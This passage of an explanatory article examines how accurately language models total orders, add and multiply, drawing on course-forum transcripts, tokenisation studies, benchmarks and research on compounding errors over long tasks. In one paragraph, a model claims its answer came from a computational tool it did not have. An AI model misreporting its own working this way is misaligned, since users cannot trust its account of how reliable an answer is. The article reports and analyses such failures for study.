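# Can language models total an order from a price list, and does training teach them procedures or answer patterns?

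## What does it take to total an order from a price list?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and answers by producing one piece at a time. In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, OpenAI and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI published a short course on building software with such models. Andrew Ng reported over 300,000 sign-ups in under a week in his letter announcing the course, *New course — ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*. One exercise was a chatbot that took pizza orders. Its prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) contained the whole menu with prices, so the chatbot had every number it needed. Learners soon began posting the chatbot's wrong totals on the course forum.

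In *Funny error in pizza bot*, a learner ordered a large cheese pizza at $10.95, mushrooms at $1.50 and a medium coke at $2.00, which comes to $14.45. The chatbot charged $12.45, leaving out the coke. After a complaint, it offered $12.95, which left out the mushrooms. Its next reply listed all three prices correctly but totalled them at $13.45, a dollar short, as if it had failed to carry the 1 from the cents to the dollars. The learner then supplied the correct total, and the chatbot accepted it but went back to $12.95 in its closing summary. In *Short Course Chatbot*, another learner ordered a medium pepperoni pizza and a large cheese pizza and got the total for two mediums.

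The course ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which are now several generations old, so these transcripts don't show what a model of late 2026 can do. They are still useful because a missing coke, a price from the wrong row and a lost dollar are failures at different parts of the job.

### One order, worked through

Take a stationery order with four lines and a 15% discount.

| Item | Price | Quantity | Line | Line less 15%, unrounded |
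|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | 3.75 | 4 | 15.00 | 12.75 |
| Pen | 1.20 | 12 | 14.40 | 12.24 |
| Stapler | 8.49 | 1 | 8.49 | 7.2165 |
| Folder | 0.65 | 15 | 9.75 | 8.2875 |
| Total | | | 47.64 | 40.494 |

The subtotal is 47.64, but the discounted total depends on when you round. Rounding once, at the end, gives 40.49. Rounding each discounted line to the cent and then adding gives 12.75 + 12.24 + 7.22 + 8.29 = 40.50. Discounting and rounding the unit prices first (to 3.19, 1.02, 7.22 and 0.55) gives 40.47. All three are correct arithmetic, so the price list must state the rounding rule for the order to have a single correct total.

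Real tax rules also allow more than one way of rounding. Under the Massachusetts General Court's statute *Computation of tax*, sellers carry sales tax to the third decimal place and round up when that digit exceeds 4, but they may compute the tax per item or per invoice. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, rounds half a penny or more upwards, but in *Rounding on invoices and rounding at retailers* it tells its officers to allow another method if the result is fair and reasonable. Cash totals may also need rounding because the US Treasury has stopped minting pennies. According to Streamlined Sales Tax's *Penny Elimination* (2026), guidance from a group of US states that coordinate their sales taxes, retailers may need to round cash totals to the nearest nickel, though the tax calculation stays the same. Totals of 40.49 and 40.50 would then both be charged as 40.50, and 40.47 as 40.45.

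Six operations go into the order:

- reading which items the customer wants and how many
- finding each price
- multiplying price by quantity
- adding the lines
- applying rules such as the discount
- rounding

Each operation can fail on its own, and each failure produces a different wrong total. Misreading 12 pens as 2 gives a subtotal of 35.64. Taking the folder's price from the pen row gives 55.89. The last line adds 9.75 to a running total of 37.89. The cents add up to 1.64, and dropping the carry (the amount that passes to the next column when a column overflows) gives 46.64. Subtracting 15 instead of 15% gives 32.64. The total is exact only if every operation succeeds, and each line on the order adds more operations.

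This breakdown also helps explain a larger set of wrong totals. Fair Observer's *Is ChatGPT Smart Enough To Take a Pizza Order Correctly?* (2025) reported a test of gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 by someone whose company sells a competing ordering system. The order was four pizzas at $18 and three calzones at $15.99, which comes to $119.97. The tester ran it ten times in fresh sessions and got, among other totals, $107.97, $119.93, $95.93, $86.97 and $161.94, even though the order summaries showed the right item prices. Four pizzas at $17.99 and three calzones come to exactly $119.93, though the article finds the missing four cents inexplicable and treats the wrong totals as close to random. A later wrong answer in the same series, $101.97, is the price of three pizzas and three calzones. These matches suggest that some of the wrong totals came from a mistake in a single operation, but they don't prove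 it, since different mistakes can produce the same total.

The article suggests an accuracy of 20%, but that figure counts only the sessions in which the chatbot also avoided irrelevant questions about toppings and sauces. According to the article's session notes, the first total was right in four sessions, and in one of those the model wrote out its working.

### How a model produces the answer

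A model reads and writes text in units called tokens, and a number may be one token or several. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models split every number into single digits, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits. So 47.64 is five tokens in the first group of models (4, 7, the point, 6, 4) and three in the second (47, the point, 64).

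The split matters because each pass through the network yields exactly one token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, use the example 347 + 231 = 578. A model that writes digit by digit has three passes for the answer, and each pass can read the digits already written, whereas a model with a token for 578 must work out all three digits in one pass. Training also differs, because when the whole-number model gets one digit wrong, the error signal applies to the entire token and does not identify the wrong digit.

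To see how much this matters, they trained small networks from scratch on three-digit addition, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. At their best checkpoints, networks that read and wrote single digits got every held-out sum right, while those that read and wrote whole numbers averaged 85%. But networks that read digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9%, so the whole-number format seems to make addition harder, though not impossible, to learn.

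In ordinary text, numbers start with the highest place value, so a model writes them from left to right while carries travel from right to left. In 37.89 + 9.75, the digit before the decimal point is 6 if the cents add up to less than a dollar and 7 if they don't. A model that answers at once has to write the 7 before any of the cents. As Baeumel and colleagues point out, training rewards only the prediction of the next token, so the model must learn any looking ahead as a by-product of getting the current digit right. They also surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mention how the tested models split numbers into tokens, while 83 compare models that split them differently without mentioning the difference. Part of the gap between two models' arithmetic scores may therefore come from how they split numbers.

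A model can avoid totalling the order in a single pass by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. For the stationery order, it might write "4 × 3.75 = 15.00", then "12 × 1.20 = 14.40", and so on. Every later pass can use these results, so no single pass has to handle the whole order. The 2023 course taught this technique in another lesson, where a model had to grade a student's maths, but the pizza chatbot had no instruction to work this way. According to a forum reply in *Incorrect grading in the "Evaluate Student Solution" prompt*, the grading model tends to agree with the student's wrong answer when the prompt asks for a verdict straight away, but catches the mistake when the prompt tells it to work out its own solution first.

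Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked, and they rely on it heavily for arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes the frontier models of its time as depending on "excessive amounts of reasoning tokens to solve arithmetic problems", and proposes a new way of encoding numbers so that models need fewer tokens. Alternatively, a model can use a tool, handing the computation to a calculator or a program and using the result. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know whether the model answered at once, wrote out its steps or ran code, because these are close to being three different systems.

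A model's abilities here depend on its training, which happens in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. It then trains on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 50 or 100 billion that accustom it to long documents. The next stage is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Olmo 3 was fine-tuned first on model responses to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning on checked answers, in which the model writes its own steps and is rewarded when a check confirms the final answer. The team used one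 base model to make both a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning, and an "Instruct" version, which replies directly and whose training includes examples of calling outside functions. A restaurant that fine-tuned a model on thousands of past orders paired with their totals, with no working shown, would be using a narrower method called answer-only training.

### Procedure or answer pattern

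By the end of training, a model has seen an enormous number of sums, and a correct total could come from either a procedure or an answer pattern. A procedure is a rule for computing the answer that works for every valid input, including longer and unfamiliar ones. An answer pattern is a learned association between features of a question and its answer, and it is accurate only for questions similar to the training examples. Both may give the same total on a familiar order, so telling them apart requires testing the model on altered orders and seeing how its accuracy changes.

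Prices are the easiest thing to change. If notebooks go from 3.75 to 3.85, a model that follows a procedure will raise the subtotal by exactly 0.40, to 48.04. A model that learned an answer pattern from the old list will tend to give the old total or something close to it. Memorising the totals is hard because four items in quantities from 1 to 20 allow 160,000 different orders, and one new price changes all their totals.

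A slightly different test uses new items. If an invented product priced at 8.49 replaces the stapler, a procedure still gives 47.64, because it uses the name only to find the row. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something it had learned about staplers. Numbers can also be familiar or unfamiliar. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) cites earlier research which found that models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that occur more often in the training text. The steps of column addition are the same for common and rare prices, so this finding suggests that models use answer patterns. It isn't conclusive, because a model might also read rare numbers less reliably and then add them by a correct rule.

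Longer orders are the classic test of whether a model has learned a procedure, since a rule for adding a line to a running total applies to the fortieth line as it does to the fourth. Correct performance on problems longer than any in training is called length generalisation. A gradual decline in accuracy doesn't rule out a procedure, because a model with a sound procedure that makes occasional errors has more chances to make them as orders grow. A sharp drop just beyond the lengths in the training data would count against a procedure.

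Errors can also help distinguish a procedure from an answer pattern. Someone who makes a mistake in column addition tends to be off by one carry or one line, and the mistake can be found in their working. An answer pattern produces totals that look plausible for that sort of order, perhaps with the right size and a typical ending such as .99, but the error can't be traced to a single faulty step. Finally, researchers can look inside the network for parts that compute column sums and carries across many different problems, which they should find if it follows a procedure. If it relies on answer patterns, they should instead find parts that respond to particular numbers or ranges.

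Researchers who control the training data can test this more directly. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, distinguish the two kinds of reasoning by what happens when similar examples are removed from the training data. For addition, they took all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, removed a block of 441 neighbouring sums around 50 + 50, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the block. Removing the block should barely affect the accuracy of a model that has learned the rule, but a model that relies on similar cases should fail in the middle of the block.

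Developers usually keep training data secret, but some publish it, which lets researchers search it for the test questions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched 2,581,998 fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning records for the exact sums in its test. It found 76 of the two-digit sums, one four-digit sum (9999 + 1 = 10000) and no six-digit sums, so a model could not have answered a six-digit sum by copying that exact sum from these records. The search left out the pretraining text, and it can't rule out that a model learned a looser pattern from similar sums. The study therefore also compared each sum with others that have the same result and the same carries, such as 346 + 232 and 347 + 231. Memorising one sum of such a pair would not help a model answer the other.

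A model can combine procedures and answer patterns, and this is probably common. Hu and colleagues note that even column addition relies on memory, since adding 42 and 57 requires knowing that 2 + 7 is 9. They call such facts unit rules, and they count reasoning as rule-based when the unit rules it needs are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. There are 100 single-digit additions but about 100 million pairs of prices up to 99.99, so a model that needed to have seen each pair would not count as rule-based. A model could also follow a procedure for adding lines but rely on an answer pattern for 12 × 1.20, or use rules when it writes out steps and association when it answers immediately.

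A wrong total doesn't show that the procedure is missing, either. A cashier who knows how to add will still sometimes forget a carry, more often on a long order or late in a shift. These mistakes happen with familiar and unfamiliar prices alike, and a recount usually catches them. Errors from an answer pattern occur mostly where training examples are sparse, and recounting does little to correct them. A single total of $13.45 for a pizza, mushrooms and a coke could come from either the procedure or an answer pattern.

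## How accurately do current models add and multiply?

The most recent measurement, from the end of October 2026, is in *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026). Mohsenvand gave ten language models the same 220 problems: sums of two numbers with 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 digits each, and products of two numbers with 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 or 20 digits, with 20 problems per length. The prompt asked for the exact integer. All ten models ran with a chain of thought and a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply, reasoning included. The smallest also ran without a chain of thought, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A reply that ran out of tokens counted as wrong. The settings Mohsenvand lists include no calculator or code tool.

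| Model | Sums, 10–30 digits (of 40) | Sums, 100 digits (of 20) | Sums, 300 digits (of 20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products, 2–6 digits (of 60) | Products, 10–20 digits (of 60) | All (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 60 | 60 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 60 | 60 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 60 | 60 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 60 | 60 | 199 |
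| Mistral-Large-4 | 40 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 60 | 47 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 60 | 33 | 156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 39 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 60 | 38 | 152 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 39 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 55 | 27 | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no chain of thought | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The top three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, got every product right, although multiplying two 20-digit numbers on paper takes 400 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. They also got every sum of up to 100 digits right, and all 20 of their errors came on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

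Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens in nine of its 13 failures. The budget allows about 32 tokens for each column of a thousand-digit sum, and fewer if the model first copies out both numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had tokens left. Their seven wrong answers were complete, had the same form as the correct ones, and differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. Each model tried each problem only once, so the gap between scores of 217 and 216 is too small to show that one model is better.

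The other models in the table are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Most of their failures were also exhausted budgets, though Gemma 4 31B finished 46 of its 64 wrong answers. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did worse when it wrote out its steps: it solved 3 problems instead of 23 and ran out of tokens on the other 217. Room to write helps only a model that can get to the end of its working. (Mohsenvand built the paper's main subject, a system certified to calculate exactly, from this same small model, and it solved all 220.)

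The top three models each solved all 180 problems outside the two longest kinds of sum, but a test of this size can't establish that a model is right every time. A model that gets 1.7% of such problems wrong would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. The true error rate is probably much lower for the short problems.

### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Models from 2024 and 2025 did far worse on much shorter sums. *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study by Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), tested each model on 10,000 sums, made from 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for "just the answer". The marking was generous, since a reply that gave two different answers passed if either one was right.

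Accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model that worked without code, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Accuracy fell unevenly as the numbers got longer, with some models doing better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones. Rewording the prompt made no significant difference.

Most of the wrong answers come from two kinds of mistake. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. For example, the correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. If the second number is shifted one place to the right, the calculation becomes 5555550 + 123456, which gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum like this one.

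The other is what they call a close carry error, which happens when a column adds up to 9 or 10, right at the border between carrying and not carrying. In 10 + 19 the units make 9, so there is nothing to carry, and a model that carries anyway gets 39 instead of 29. In 11 + 19 the units make 10, and a model that forgets the carry gets 20 instead of 30. Mistakes at these borders were much more common than other carrying mistakes. (The pizza chatbot's lost dollar was a different case, because its column of tenths came to 14.)

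Misalignment and carry errors together account for 92.4% of the errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, 77.5% for GPT-4o, 62.9% for GPT-5, 60.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55.6% for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

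Close carry errors seem to strike more or less at random. Suppose a sum contains n close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others. The chance of a correct answer is then

(1 − p)^n.

About a fifth of all columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. The model would get 86% of such sums right if p were 1%, but only 46% if p were 5%.

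To test the formula, Bie and colleagues took the sums with exactly 15 close carries, set p to match each model's overall error rate, and counted how many close carries the model handled correctly before its first mistake. The results were often close to the formula's predictions, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry than the formula predicts, so the formula is an approximation.

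Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found a similar weakness when the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers. Most of its errors were digits that were off by one, and they clustered where a slightly larger or smaller sum in the columns to the right would have changed the carry. This small open model showed the same pattern of errors as the large commercial ones.

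These errors could come from a procedure with slips or from an answer pattern. A model that follows the rule for column addition but executes it unreliably would be expected to make independent slips at a constant rate. A model that only estimates the sum of the columns to the right would also fail mainly at the borders, where a small misjudgement changes the digit. Bie and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and conclude that the models rely on "error-prone strategies" rather than a dependable method of addition.

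Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran with code execution, which let it add with a short Python script. This version did much better than all the others but still made some errors. Sometimes it didn't use the tool, and sometimes it miscopied the script's answer, but the Python additions themselves weren't the problem.

### What three-digit tokens do to a sum

Digit misalignment has a lot to do with how models split numbers into tokens. In the clearest experiment, now an old one, Singh and Strouse (2024, *Tokenization counts*) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models split long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, makes the models group digits from the right, as people do.

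Writing the numbers with commas raised accuracy on 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. The sums were the same with and without commas, and the models saw eight solved examples in both conditions.

Left-to-right grouping reduces accuracy when the answer has more digits than either of the numbers being added. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the first group in each of the two numbers starts at the millions, but the first group of the answer, 118, starts at the ten millions, so none of the groups line up. GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of these sums right. Nearly all of its wrong answers had the first three digits correct and the fourth digit wrong. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, accuracy was about the same with and without commas.

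Singh and Strouse ruled out two simpler explanations for why commas help. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well, so the benefit doesn't come from making numbers look more like those in ordinary text. Extra symbols that left the grouping unchanged didn't help, which rules out the idea that they simply give the model more passes to compute with. The number of carries made little difference. Singh and Strouse take the regular fourth-digit error as a sign that GPT-3.5 was following some systematic method, if a flawed one, rather than loosely matching sums to similar ones from its training. That's a reasonable inference, though it leaves the method unidentified.

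*AI-rithmetic* also links errors to how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 appear to use tokens of up to three digits, and when they misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models use a separate token for each digit and typically shifted a number by one place. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three, because other lengths leave a token of one or two digits at the end.

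The evidence on whether single-digit tokens are better is mixed. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which they consistently were, but Bie and colleagues found more misalignment overall in the models that use them. The commercial models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether single-digit tokens are better.

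The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls tokenisation the main structural obstacle to exact arithmetic. The evidence for that is strongest when models answer immediately. Even in 2023, a model could largely overcome the problem by rewriting the sum first. When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 repeat each sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the sums already had commas. The effect of tokenisation was also weaker in GPT-4, although it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presume to be a smaller model.

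### Newer models or more room to write?

The web page *LLM Mental Math* (2025) reports an informal test of 67 models on seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The post on the first round, *are llms any good at mental math*, gives average scores of 96% on 12 × 12, 66% on 1,234 × 5,678, 24% on two six-digit numbers and 10% on two seven-digit numbers. No model passed the nine-digit problem in May 2025. In the update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven problems on all five attempts.

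The nine-digit comparison is unfair to the older models. JavaScript had rounded the expected answer in the first round, so an exact reply would not have matched it, and nobody reran those models after the correction. The seven-digit problem is a safer comparison, and scores on it still rose sharply, from 10% on average to a perfect score for the best models. Progress was uneven, though, with Qwen 3.7 Plus scoring 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite only 10.

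The models in this test could write out their working, but this didn't always help. On the seven-digit problem, DeepSeek V3 used several methods that gave different results, then attributed its final answer to "a reliable computational tool" that it didn't have. Its answer was 10,989,343,694,778, and the correct product is 10,989,169,755,678.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026), a more careful study, seems at first to contradict these scores. It measures the difficulty of a product by its load, the total number of digits in the two numbers multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36 the load is 4 × 4 = 16. In the study's fitted curves, accuracy falls to 50% at a load of about 53 for GPT-4o and about 69 for GPT-5.4. The product of two four-digit numbers with no zeros has a load of 64. But GPT-5.4 Mini, presumably the weaker model, got 30 of 35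 attempts right in the informal test. Twenty of the 35 had loads of 81 or more, so it must have got at least 15 of those right.

The most likely explanation is the amount each model writes. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes at loads of up to 100, but it used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on batches that they finished in minutes. It began to make mistakes only at a load of around 360, roughly equivalent to multiplying two ten-digit numbers. Balter and colleagues didn't vary the amount of writing for a single model, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the models.

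At the opposite extreme, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gave small open models no room to write out working. The models saw only the product and an equals sign and could write at most ten tokens. Across 16,991 products of numbers with one to four digits, accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models in this group were recent in October 2026, so recent models aren't necessarily good at arithmetic. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of products of two two-digit numbers right and 2.6% of products of two three-digit numbers. The much larger Gemma 4 31B, with a chain of thought, made no mistakes on Mohsenvand's products of up to six digits.

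The October comparison and *AI-rithmetic* differ in at least two ways. The newer test used newer models and gave them a large budget for reasoning, whereas the older test asked for only the answer. Some of the older models can reason before they reply, but Bie and colleagues don't report reasoning settings, so it's hard to say how much hidden reasoning went into each answer. Nobody has run the 2025 models under the 2026 conditions on the same sums, so although the improvement is real, we can't say exactly how much of it came from better models and how much from more written reasoning.

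The survey also reports that reasoning models, despite their gains, can get worse at trivial calculations. Qwen3.5-27B is a mild example. It ran out of tokens on two of its 20 ten-digit sums, which each require adding only ten columns.

### From thousand-digit sums to prices

Totaling an order doesn't require adding thousand-digit numbers. In the stationery order, the hardest addition was 37.89 + 9.75, a four-digit number plus a three-digit one, and the hardest multiplication was a two-digit quantity times a three-digit price. Long sums are still useful as tests because they repeat the same small step so often that rare mistakes show up.

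Results on long sums give a rough estimate of how often these models would get a short sum wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered a combined 36 of 40 sums with 1,000-digit numbers and 37 of 40 with 300-digit numbers. If every column has the same independent chance p of an error, the 1,000-digit results give (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.9, so p is about 1 in 10,000. The 300-digit results give about 2.6 in 10,000. Adding two four-digit prices takes four columns, so these rates imply one wrong sum in every 1,000 to 2,400.

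That is probably too pessimistic. An answer with hundreds of wrong digits suggests that the model dropped or shifted a digit in a very long string, not that it got a single carry wrong. That kind of slip is much less likely in a number as short as 37.89. Three-digit grouping is also mostly not a problem for amounts below $1,000, because the whole-dollar part fits into one token. It can still be a problem for larger amounts, because a model that groups digits from the left splits 1299 into 129 and 9.

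For small problems, the direct evidence is better than the estimate. The eight highest-scoring models in Mohsenvand's comparison solved all 160 of their ten-digit sums and all 480 of their products of two- to six-digit numbers. These problems are at least as large as any on a normal bill. With no errors in 640 answers, the average error rate for such models is unlikely to be above about half a percent and could be far lower.

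Without a long chain of thought, models are less accurate with larger numbers, even on an ordinary bill. An order of 24 units at 18.99 has a load of 36 if the price is in cents. On the curves from Balter and colleagues, accuracy at that load is about 99.5% for GPT-5.4, 98% for Grok 4.20 and 91% for GPT-4o. For 4 × 3.75, which has a load of 16, all three are above 99%. These figures are read from smooth curves rather than counted from actual answers, so small differences are not reliable. Gemma 4 E2B, answering immediately, was right only 11.6% of the time when multiplying a two-digit number by a four-digit number.

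Wrong products of this kind can be hard to spot. In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. On a line worth $455.76, that would be about $5.

A model's accuracy can also depend on how the numbers in a price list are written. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) varied only the script or punctuation of 336 calculations, which used whole numbers and decimals of one to eight digits. Accuracy fell substantially for scripts and formats that are rare in training text. The American and British style, as in 922,436.38, made up 63% of the formatted numbers they counted, while the style common in continental Europe and Latin America, as in 922.436,38, made up under 7%. A model might therefore total the same prices less accurately for a shop in Berlin than for one in Boston.

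## Can models look up many prices and keep a correct running total?

A model that is good at looking up prices and adding two amounts may not be good at doing both over a whole order. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using something very close to a price list.

Sinha and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one or more words from the dictionary and had to look up their numbers, add them to a running total and reply with the new total. In the sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total is 57. "Doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) then take it to −39. The prompt supplies every number and each turn names the words to look up, so the model doesn't have to plan or recall facts. The researchers drew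 new random numbers for every run, so no model could have learned the totals in training.

In some ways this is easier than totaling an order, since there are no quantities, cents or discounts. The negative numbers also keep the total small, typically a few hundred away from zero after 100 words.

The main experiment used two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion). Each turn had one word, and the models did not write out their working. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept a correct total for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

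The near-perfect results on the first turn are weak evidence that models can add, because the total starts at zero and the answer is just the number next to the word. Some failures also involved formatting. About a tenth of samples broke the format rules, and the share was higher for Qwen3-8B, which often wrote a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", instead of just the result.

Sinha and colleagues then scored the parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up a word or only had to add two random numbers. When they received the numbers directly and added each one to their own previous total, accuracy declined slowly but stayed well above that on the full task. So the difficulty is mostly in keeping a total up to date while also looking things up. This difficulty is larger than the separate scores would suggest, because a model that falls below 50% by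 turn 15 has averaged less than 95.5% accuracy per turn, and two nearly perfect operations in a row should do better than that.

### How small error rates add up

Independent errors add up over an order as they do over the close carries in a long sum. Let p now be the step accuracy, the share of single steps that a model gets right. If the model never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. To find the number of steps H at which this chance has fallen to some level s, set

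p^H = s

and take logarithms of both sides, which gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length, and they usually set s to one half.

| Step accuracy | Chance that 20 steps are all right | Horizon length (s = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 6,932 |

When p is close to 1, H is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps but makes the horizon about ten times longer, which is the effect the paper's title refers to.

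If each line of a 20-line order counts as three steps (a lookup, a multiplication and an addition), the order takes 60 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the total would be right only 55% of the time, and at 99.9% it would be right 94% of the time.

Errors compound the same way in recent models when the steps are much bigger. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested six models on computer tasks made of consecutive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, that gap grew to 47% versus 16%. Because the averages are geometric means, they multiply out to these results by construction, so the figures illustrate the formula but don't test it.

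Both of the formula's assumptions fail in practice. Step accuracy isn't constant. In the dictionary task, accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Models also sometimes correct their mistakes, especially when they write out their working.

### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy might fall during a run because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

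Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were close to perfect with a correct history, so scale had largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

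The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only the effect, not its cause.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for errors of this kind. Let q be the error rate when everything so far is correct, and suppose that the error rate at each step rises by c times the sum of the error rates at all earlier steps. Then the error rate at step t is

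q(1 + c)^(t − 1).

If q is 0.1% and c is 5%, the error rate is about 0.25% at step 20 and 12.5% at step 100. The paper doesn't fit the formula to data, so these values only illustrate how quickly errors could grow in such a process.

Self-conditioning can't cause a model's first mistake, because the history contains no errors until then, and that first mistake already makes the total wrong. It does affect whether the model recovers. The pizza chatbot's return to an earlier wrong total after a correction looks like the same effect, although one transcript can't prove it.

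Reasoning models seem to be much less vulnerable to errors in their history. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may push a model towards getting the task right rather than just continuing the text. The setup also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models worked out each new turn without using their old answers. Ordinary Gemma 3 models still got worse when the history contained errors, even when prompted to write out their steps.

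The harm from a bad history also depends on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as the controller, giving each a history with either its own earlier replies or the correct ones. With short prompts, the choice of history made no difference. With one long, over-detailed prompt, models given their own replies drifted from the correct answers within ten turns and never recovered, while those given the correct history did not drift over all 36 turns. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a handoff that it got right when given the correct history.

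One remedy is to keep only the most recent turns of the conversation. This helped models stay accurate for longer in the dictionary task, where they need only the latest total. Asking them to check their previous answers worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 early on but used up the context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) warns that deleting an error from an agent's history does not undo its effects outside the conversation. For example, if a chatbot has already added a wrong item to an order, deleting the message about it leaves the item on the bill.

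### What breaks a running count

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several operations within the same run. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write the number of records processed so far, copy a code, add two whole numbers, and flag the record if the code had appeared before.

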